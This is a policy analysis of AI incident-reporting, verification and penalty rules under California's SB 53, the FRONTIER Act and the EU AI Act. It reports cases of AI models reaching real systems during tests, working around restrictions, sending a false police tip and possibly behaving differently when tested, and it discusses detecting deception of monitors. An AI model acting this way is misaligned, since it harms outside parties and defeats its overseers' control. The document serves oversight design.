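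Developers can redact these reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Under SB 53, they must describe and justify each redaction where they can, and keep the redacted text for five years. The FRONTIER Act would also require them to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, which is an improvement because a regulator can hardly judge whether a redaction is justified without seeing what was removed.

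### Regular reports on internal use

A developer may use a model internally for months before publishing anything about it. To cover this period, SB 53 requires large developers to send quarterly summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page describes the secure portal for filing them. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, according to the California State Assembly analysis, but the final law keeps even the summaries confidential.

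If a developer began using a new model internally on 5 January and sent its summary on 31 March, the state would first learn of the risk 85 days after internal use began, and the developer could have released the model to the public by then.

SB 53 also allows a developer to choose a different schedule if the schedule is "reasonable" and the developer notifies Cal OES in writing. The FRONTIER Act has the same three-month default but would require the Under Secretary to agree to any other schedule. Neither requires the developer to report when it starts using a much more capable model. A drafter could require a short notice within a week of the start of extensive internal use and leave the details for the quarterly summary.

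Pressure for more disclosure at this stage has grown since the summer. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations accused AI companies of not being fully open about cases in which they lost control of unreleased models (ARI, 2026). The groups asked for mandatory federal standards and for independent evaluations of models before both internal use and release.

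### Which incidents a developer must report

SB 53 requires developers to report four types of "critical safety incident". The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The third is a loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

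The legislature added the injury conditions late. The Assembly analysis lists an amendment that narrowed certain incident types to those that "actually result in harm". The FRONTIER Act uses the same four types but drops the injury conditions for stolen weights and loss of control. S.5061 defines incidents much more broadly, including any event that materially increases the risk of an AI system endangering life, health, property or the environment, but reporting would be voluntary. The table applies these definitions to four hypothetical events in which nobody is hurt.

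| Event | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text | S.5061 (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights | No report | Report | Probably covered |
| An agent leaves its test environment and enters another company's system | No report, unless it also deceived the developer | Report, if this is a "loss of control" | Covered |
| In ordinary use, a model hides its actions from the developer's monitoring | Report, if catastrophic risk is materially higher | The same | Probably covered |
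| Monitoring stops an agent just before it enters another company's system | No report, unless it also deceived the developer | Probably no report | Probably covered |

The last event is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. AI catastrophes are rare, so a regulator that waits for one will learn very little beforehand from actual harm. Near misses also often have causes that other companies share. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the four cases in which Claude models reached the internet during tests all involved environments built by the same outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Any other developer that used this partner would have had good reason to check its own tests, but SB 53 would not have required a report that could prompt that check.

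A near miss is hard to define. A model that refuses a dangerous request has, in a sense, narrowly avoided causing harm, and models refuse such requests constantly. "Loss of control" is nearly as vague, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act does not define it. Anthropic could argue that it had not lost control of models that were attacking targets as instructed, even though the targets turned out to be real. A list of specific events, such as any unauthorised access to an outside system, would leave less room for argument.

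### Deadlines for incident reports

The deadlines range from hours to a month. The EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets specific deadlines.

| Instrument | Deadline for the first report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
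| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | In effect; voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | House bill |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days | House bill |
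| Warner's September 2026 bill | 30 days or 72 hours | Senate bill |

Illinois's SB 315, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts as enacted, also provides for incident reports. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, would have the Commerce Department decide which models and events to cover. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, the department would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents.

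When a reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. Under SB 53, it starts on "discovering" an incident, while under the FRONTIER Act it starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Suppose engineers notice odd network traffic on 1 March, have good evidence by 4 March that someone has stolen a model's weights, and confirm the theft on 20 March. Under the FRONTIER Act, the report would be due on 7 March. Under SB 53, it would be due on 4 April if the theft had led to an injury and "discovering" meant confirming.

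In both texts, the 24-hour rule overrides the general deadline and requires developers to send the urgent report to a law enforcement agency or, in California, another suitable authority. A developer might argue that it then has no duty to report to the AI regulator, which would not learn of the most serious incidents. Adding the words "in addition" would easily fix this flaw by making clear that developers must report to both.

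### When the developer finds out late

A short reporting deadline does not help if nobody notices the incident. Anthropic disclosed the first of its test incidents on 30 July 2026, after reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation records, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A later search of 481 million transcripts brought the number of incidents to four.

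On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported more cases, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a Philadelphia police website a false tip about unsolved murders, which was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

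Suppose the model sent the tip on 10 July and Anthropic found it on 10 September, 62 days later. If the law required a report, the regulator would receive it within 65 days of the event under a 72-hour deadline, or within 77 days under a 15-day deadline. In both cases, most of the delay would come before the deadline started.

SB 53 would not have required a report, because nobody was hurt. Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models, and if this one took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the incident-reporting duties in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would not cover it. SB 53 encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving models below that threshold.

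A deadline that starts with discovery also favours developers that do not look hard for incidents. A company that searches its logs every day will find more incidents, and owe more reports, than one that searches twice a year. Representative Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act tries to fix this by extending the reporting duty to incidents that a developer should have known about. She released a summary on 19 November, with the bill text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

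The revised standard will be hard to apply unless regulators also define adequate monitoring. Anthropic could reasonably say that no company would have spotted one spam message among hundreds of millions of transcripts. Automated searches help, but one that wrongly flagged only one transcript in 100,000 would still produce about 4,800 false alarms to check in a search of 481 million.

A narrower duty would be more practical. The law could require developers to search the logs of any agent with live internet access within seven days of each run. If developers also had 72 hours to report what they found, the regulator would know within ten days of the run. Developers would have to keep the logs, but they could reduce the number to search by giving fewer test agents internet access.

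### Whistleblowers

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who tells the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues that the company has violated the law, for example by failing to report an incident. The same protection covers an employee who reports company activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

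Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except any the report accuses. If an employee sues and shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

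These protections are strong but cover only a small group, the employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That may leave out an engineer on a product team who sees something alarming. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report legal violations, but it may not protect those who report a near miss, because a company does not violate SB 53 if it does not disclose an event it had no duty to report.

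The legislature also removed contractors from the bill's protections, according to the Assembly analysis. Anthropic's incidents make that look like a mistake, because the people best placed to notice the faulty test environments may have worked for the outside partner, and SB 53's new chapter would not have covered them. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which applies to violations of the AI Act, protects contractors as well as employees.

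The June draft of the federal bill had a section on whistleblowers, but the FRONTIER Act dropped it, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Since the act would override state laws on the same subjects, its drafters should at least state that California's whistleblower rules remain in force. Otherwise developers will have grounds to argue that those rules no longer protect employees.

### Confidentiality and paperwork

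Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. The exemption makes sense because a report on stolen weights could show other thieves how to get in, and companies will probably write more frankly if journalists cannot request the reports. Cal OES can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The law has no provision for passing them to other developers, who could use them to look for the same fault in their own systems.

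From January 2027, Cal OES must also produce a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. The FRONTIER Act would require a similar federal report from 2028. There are so few large developers that people in the industry will recognise the company if a report describes an incident in useful detail, but nobody will learn much from a report that gives only a count.

Critics often object that reporting rules produce paper without insight. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes industry complaints about the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements". If a very large developer under the FRONTIER Act released or substantially modified four models in a year, it would need a registration statement, a framework review, four release reports, four internal-use summaries, a compliance audit, two verifier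 assessments and a formal response to each assessment. That total of 15 documents is not obviously excessive for a company that has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years.

The objection is stronger when applied to what the documents contain. On SB 53's incident form, a developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use. The developer could fill it in without explaining the cause or what it had changed since. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer reports the chain of events, an analysis of the root cause, its response, and any related pattern of near misses, which makes one such report more useful than many of California's forms.

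Duplication is also a fair complaint, because a single incident could require separate reports to California, New York, Illinois and the EU. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting Cal OES designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident rules are at least as strict as California's. A developer that follows the designated rules then satisfies California's. Agencies also have to read the reports they receive, and Ziosi treats the triage of incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

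### How aviation handles near misses

Aviation has both mandatory and voluntary reporting. American aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of accidents and of listed serious incidents, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody is hurt. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can voluntarily report lesser problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives the penalty.

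*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws on other sectors' experience to recommend that AI policy combine mandatory, voluntary and public reports. SB 53 has mandatory reports and a channel for the public, and S.5061 would add voluntary reports with a wide definition. None of the existing texts offers developers a waiver like the one pilots receive for reporting a near miss. Such a waiver would have to exclude deliberate violations and incidents that caused serious harm.

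Near-miss reports can show where an accident is likely. NASA's system contains ten reports of near collisions at Burbank airport in California between 2016 and 2026, according to Reason Foundation's *Serious safety concerns for travelers using Southern California's airports*. In one, a helicopter flew directly over a small passenger plane.

Somebody has to act on the information in incident reports. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac River near Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then went through existing flight records for the airport and found 85 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner had come within about 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The Federal Aviation Administration could have found the same pattern before the crash. California's SB 53 requires the state's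 Office of Emergency Services to review each incident report from a developer, but it does not require the office to look for patterns across reports or to warn anyone about them.

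## Verifying that tests were done and describe the model in use

A regulator that receives a test report must decide how much to trust it. The developer may have skipped a test it describes, or run it too lightly to find anything. It may also have tested a different version of the model from the one its customers use. How much outsiders can check depends on what the company must give them access to. A developer's own statement gives the least assurance. Inspecting its records gives more, and an independent audit gives more still. Evaluators inside the company and government tests usually give the most, although each can find things the other would miss.

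### Statements, records and audits

A statement by the developer requires no outside access. The public learns what the company is willing to vouch for, and a law can punish the company for lying. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would forbid developers to knowingly include anything inaccurate in a release report or to convey a false impression, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

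But an accurate statement can still tell readers less than the company knows. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report saying that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a fuller, private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. Outsiders know this only because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version.

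*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could enforce a halt to some AI research, and suggests requiring signed statements from five or more employees in different divisions. A testing law could require the same. Filing a false report would then require several people to lie, though signatures from people who had only relied on the testing team would add little.

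An inspector of records needs the test logs, transcripts of the model's answers, unredacted reports and staff who will answer questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report. Test logs would also show when a test took place, which version of the model it used and how many attempts the model had. A dishonest developer could use its own model to forge convincing transcripts. An inspector can guard against this by choosing twenty logged tests at random and watching the company repeat them.

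Test records do not show a danger that nobody tested for, and a company may leave out tests that went badly. Drug companies must register most clinical trials, which makes it harder to hide a trial with unfavourable results. An AI law could likewise require developers to log each safety test before starting it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an outside auditor would examine the whole process for compliance each year, with access to records, staff and systems, although the developer could forbid copying and note-taking or insist that the auditor work on its premises. The audit report would describe material departures from the developer's safety framework and assess its internal controls, and the developer would have to publish a redacted copy within 30 days. Such an audit gives little assurance if the framework itself is weak, because a developer can follow it while testing very little, for example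 by asking the model biology questions for one afternoon before each release.

### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

Only very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier, which would judge whether their safeguards were adequate for internal use as well as release.

To get a licence, an organisation would give the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors, and how it would prescribe corrections and check that they worked. The Under Secretary would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.

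The bill leaves the details of that independence to regulations due within 180 days of enactment. The regulations must require verifiers to report their funding sources and to audit their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. The bill does not settle whether a verifier may earn most of its income from one developer, or how soon someone who leaves a developer may assess its models. Its rules for the compliance audit are stricter: the auditor and the party it audits may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the results. Congress could extend both rules to verifiers by adding one sentence to the bill.

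The verifier could demand access to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems, and the developer could impose only confidentiality and security rules narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. The verifier would have to report any limit on access that materially affected its work. The report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold it back. If they received it on 1 June, the developer would have to tell the verifier by 15 June what it was doing about each recommendation, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that was enough. By 1 July the developer would have to send the Under Secretary the findings and the verifier's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report.

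More urgent findings have shorter deadlines. A verifier that decided an earlier favourable finding no longer held would have seven days to report this. If it determined that a model's shortcomings posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours for a possible emergency order. The 72 hours run from the verifier's determination, not from the first evidence, so a hesitant verifier could study the problem for weeks without missing the deadline.

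A verifier could lose its licence for submitting a misleading plan, departing from the plan in a way that impaired its work, losing its independence, using obsolete methods or neglecting its duties. It would also lose the licence if a model it had verified turned out to fall short of the bill's standard, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This second rule gives verifiers a good reason to report weaknesses, but also a reason to make so many precautionary recommendations that readers can't tell which ones matter.

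The bill would make verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury, so losing their licence would be nearly the only penalty they face. A regulator may hesitate to revoke a licence if only three organisations hold one. American accounting has had this problem since 2002, when the collapse of Arthur Andersen left four large firms. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the number of verifiers and how independent they seem.

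### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who visits once a year sees little of how a company behaves between visits. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version of a model also come too late, since some of the worst risks arise while the developer is using the model internally. Its example is the incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This happened much earlier in development than outsiders usually test. Testing the model alone also misses the many risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model.

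Evaluators with inside access can study both. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used non-public information shared by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to reach a conclusion that a release test could not have established: AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not highly robust ones.

Anthropic has started to give a METR team "employee-like access", according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six people receive company equipment, workspace and internal tools. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models scheme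 against their developers, Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

| Arrangement | Scope | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access; risk assessments | Anthropic can require redaction of certain sensitive findings | METR publishes its results; Anthropic has no veto |
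| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; whether models subvert controls and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Two reports; limits on using what employees say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study of monitoring is planned | OpenAI can redact confidential information | METR publishes; OpenAI can request a delay |
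| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information | One report, with no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings published |

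Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside assessors "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's embedded assessment pilot much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI also has to approve the people Transluce sends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's pledge, and compares Goodfire's part to contract work.

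The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in Transluce's terms, because the public has no other way to learn about those models. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of management but is part of OpenAI's governance, and no public authority will receive them.

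Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo Research can publish what an employee said in an interview only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to describe these constraints as an essential part of the agreement.

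METR has already had to use such a right. Between 12 August and 29 October it had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic, who conducted about fifteen interviews and accepted no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the information could speed up other developers, is fair, but the redactions leave readers to take the conclusion largely on trust. The FRONTIER Act handles this better because it would let the Under Secretary and the Attorney General read a verifier's unredacted report and its supporting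 material on request.

These terms are still looser than those OpenAI used a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints extracts from its contracts with outside testers. The contracts required OpenAI's written approval for any publication and treated anything learned from an unreleased model as confidential. By September 2026, OpenAI instead asked, in its principles for assessors, for time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit if the delay has a fixed limit, such as the 90 days that software security researchers commonly allow.

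*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR discloses that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Such ties are hard to avoid while so few people can do the work. The access problem is easier to fix, because a law could guarantee access. Scher points to American nuclear plants, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since 1978 stationed its own full-time inspectors, whom a plant's owner cannot remove.

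### Tests that a government runs

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself, either to check whether the provider complies when the documents it has requested are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand access through an API, the interface that software developers use, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can fine a provider that refuses access.

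The provider does not choose or pay these evaluators and cannot edit their findings. A government can also use classified knowledge that private testers may never see, such as which steps in making a weapon are hardest. But an API shows only how the model answers, so the Commission would have to rely on documents and questions to learn how the company monitors its internal agents. Article 92 also does not name model weights among the things the Commission may demand, though "further appropriate technical means" could be read to include them.

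The EU's power and the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would therefore catch different failures. A verifier would report on every very large developer at least twice a year, whereas the Commission could go a decade without examining a provider. But the developer would be the verifier's client. The bill comes somewhat closer to the European approach by letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings, check corrections or follow up an incident. How often either government uses its power will depend on how many qualified people it can hire.

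### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose and pay their own auditors and verifiers. Even if the fee does not depend on the result, whether they are hired again might. For example, a verifier with five clients paying equal fees could lose a fifth of its income to a more lenient competitor if it found serious problems at one of them.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment on how auditors are chosen, paid and checked. It took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers worked with the regulator to change the rules for a randomly selected group of plants. The regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had a second team repeat some of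 their measurements. In the second year, it also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors under the old rules often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. Those under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their emissions. Because the experiment changed several things together, it cannot show how much of the improvement came from having the regulator assign the auditors.

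An AI law could copy the scheme. Developers would pay a levy, and the regulator would assign verifiers and pay them with the money. The FRONTIER Act already has large developers pay registration fees, so a system for collecting the levy would exist. The industry would probably resist. In 2010 the U.S. Senate voted for a board to assign credit rating agencies, which had given high ratings to mortgage securities whose issuers paid them. The final law replaced the board with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the idea.

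A drawback of assigning verifiers is that each one needs months to learn a developer's systems. Three-year assignments would reduce this problem and still prevent a developer from dismissing a critical verifier. The regulator would also have to match verifiers' skills to the tests, since a random draw might send cybersecurity specialists to judge a biology test. If Congress prefers to let developers choose, it could at least require the Under Secretary to have a second verifier repeat part of the first one's work each year, as the bill already permits.

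Some evaluators refuse payment. METR took none for its work at Anthropic, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI, though both accept free computing. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that works on the company's premises and uses its computers only partly meets the criterion of operational independence.

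### Whether the tested model is the one in use

In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came second in a popular ranking of chatbots. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, and when the ranking's operators tested the version anyone could download, it came 32nd. The ranking did not measure safety, but the same substitution in a safety test would leave the released model untested. This can also happen without any intention to deceive, because outside testers often start before training has finished. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported that testers of its o3 model received early versions as well as the final launch candidates. Results from an early version apply to the released model only to the extent that the two behave alike.

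A hash can show whether two sets of weights are identical. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing a single weight changes the string. The tester would compute the hash of the weights it tested and file it with the regulator. After release, an inspector would compute the hash of the weights on some of the developer's servers and compare each result with the hash on file. If the developer ran a different model on 10% of its servers, an inspector who checked 30 at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of those servers (1 − 0.9^30).

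However, developers often serve compressed copies of a model to save money, and these legitimately have different hashes. The simplest rule would require testing every copy that customers will use. A less demanding rule would require full testing of the main copy and a shorter comparison for the others. The regulator also needs a record of what the hash doesn't cover, such as the instructions the developer gives the model, the filters on its answers and the tools it can use, because removing a filter can matter more than retraining the model.

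An inspector also has to confirm that the servers they are shown are the ones that answer customers. Some recent AI chips can sign a record of the software they have loaded, which could eventually make it possible to check this without a visit. Until then, outsiders can compare a service's answers with those of the tested model. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin gave the same prompts to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and to models running the original weights. The answers from 11 services differed from those of the original weights by more than chance would explain. An inspector would need a reference copy of the tested version to do the same for a closed model.

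### Whether testers drew out the model's full ability

Even a test of the right model can understate its capabilities. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had less time with o3 than with earlier OpenAI models and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. A developer can therefore get a reassuring result by giving testers little time and few tools.

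Testers can show how close they came to the limit of their methods by recording scores as they work. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks after ten hours of work on prompts and tools, 32% after 40 hours and 33% after 160. The score has levelled off, so the testers have probably found most of what their methods can find. If the last figure were 44%, the score would still be rising by 12 points for each fourfold increase in effort, and the report should not reassure readers about what a more patient attacker could get the model to do. A law could require developers to publish these intermediate scores.

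Testers also need a version of the model that does not refuse. OpenAI has given some of them "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, and has let them test with and without safeguards. If the model is open-weight, testers should also retrain it as an attacker would. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, using adversarial fine-tuning to estimate how dangerous someone could make it in biology and cybersecurity. Few outside organisations could run experiments on that scale, so OpenAI instead asked some to review its methods and results, and it changed the final procedure after their comments. Such a review can find flaws in a test's design, but it relies on the developer having run the test competently.

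### What a clean result proves

A test that finds no failures sets a limit on how common failures are, and the limit depends on the number of trials. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

Suppose testers send a model 300 disguised requests for help with a weapon, and it refuses them all. The 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot rule out a model that helps once in 100 requests. If malicious users made 20,000 such requests a year, up to about 200 could succeed. At a 1% failure rate, a single user who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding. To bring the bound down to one in 100,000, testers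 would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

Even these bounds are too low if the trials resemble each other. Testers might have written only 15 different requests and sent each one 20 times. If the model's answer depends mainly on the request, the test is closer to 15 trials than 300, and the bound rises to about 18%. The bound also applies only to the kinds of request the testers tried, and attackers will look for other kinds. A law that makes developers publish the number of attempts should therefore also make them publish the number of distinct tasks and the upper bound.

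### The Volkswagen case

All these calculations assume that a product behaves the same way in testing as in use, but Volkswagen's diesel cars did not. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary American roads. Two were Volkswagens that had met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides in a laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times.

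The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested them again and still found too much pollution. When officials threatened to withhold approval for the next year's models, the company admitted in September 2015 that its software detected laboratory tests from signs such as the steering wheel's position, and turned up the emission controls only during those tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

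Official testers had missed this for years because they followed a published procedure in a setting the software could recognise. The researchers compared laboratory results with results from the road and found a gap too large to explain away. They had not set out to catch a cheat, and they did not need to understand the software. AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Apollo Research reports from its earlier work with OpenAI.

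To run the closest equivalent of a road test for AI, independent testers would use ordinary customer accounts without telling the developer, mix test requests into realistic work, and compare the results with those of the official tests. Developers sometimes suspend accounts that make dangerous requests, so a law would have to protect registered testers from suspension. It would also have to require developers to check their own logs of real use, because an outsider with a customer account cannot test a model that a company uses only internally.

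### Finding models that nobody declared

None of these methods helps with a model that the regulator does not know about. But training a frontier model leaves traces. At 40% of its peak speed, an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips, which would draw roughly 45 megawatts. The companies that sold the chips and supplied the power would have sales records, as would a cloud company if the developer rented the computers.

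In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes using such records to look for secret training runs. Auditors of the largest data centres would receive detailed but anonymised usage reports. They could also send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that did not answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run. This would show whether the chip was in use without revealing what it was working on. A 2023 executive order required American companies to report large computing clusters and training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act would replace it.

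Usage reports would work best when a company rents its chips, because the cloud provider keeps its own records and has little reason to lie. They would work less well for a developer that owns a million chips and uses most of them to answer customers' queries. A secret run on 32,000 chips would use about 3% of its capacity, so a 5% error in the records could hide it. Auditors would have to compare the developer's job logs with its list of declared models and ask about any large job that matched no declared model.

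Smaller projects are very hard to detect. Scher cites research finding that developers made about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. Eight H100s would need about a thousand years to reach 10^26 operations, but they are enough to fine-tune many existing models, including models with stolen weights.

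A secret run above the threshold may be easier to detect through people than through chips, because some of the engineers it needs would know that the company had not declared it. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects with their help, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher recommends the same approach for reports of secret AI projects.

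## Setting penalties that deter

Better checks raise the chance that a regulator will catch a developer breaking a testing rule. Whether the developer breaks it anyway also depends on the penalty. The economist Gary Becker set out the relationship in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

p × F > g

where p is the probability that an authority detects and punishes the violation, F is the penalty, and g is what the company gains by breaking the rule. If the authority catches one violation in four, the penalty has to be more than four times the gain.

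Becker pointed out that a higher fine can deter as much as hiring more inspectors and costs the public much less. This only works up to a point, because a company cannot pay more than it owns, and courts can strike down a fine that is far out of proportion to the offence.

*The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2000) bases the fine on the harm instead of the gain. In its basic model, the ideal fine is the expected harm divided by the probability of detection, so that companies break a rule only when they gain more than others lose. Suppose skipping a test adds a 0.1% chance of a $10 billion catastrophe, or $10 million in expected harm. With a 50% chance of detection, the fine would be $20 million, and a developer that stood to gain $600 million would skip the test and pay. If the added chance of catastrophe were 10%, the right fine would be $2 billion. Nobody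 can tell with much confidence before the test which fine is right, so the penalty for skipping it should exceed the developer's gain.

### One skipped test, eight penalties

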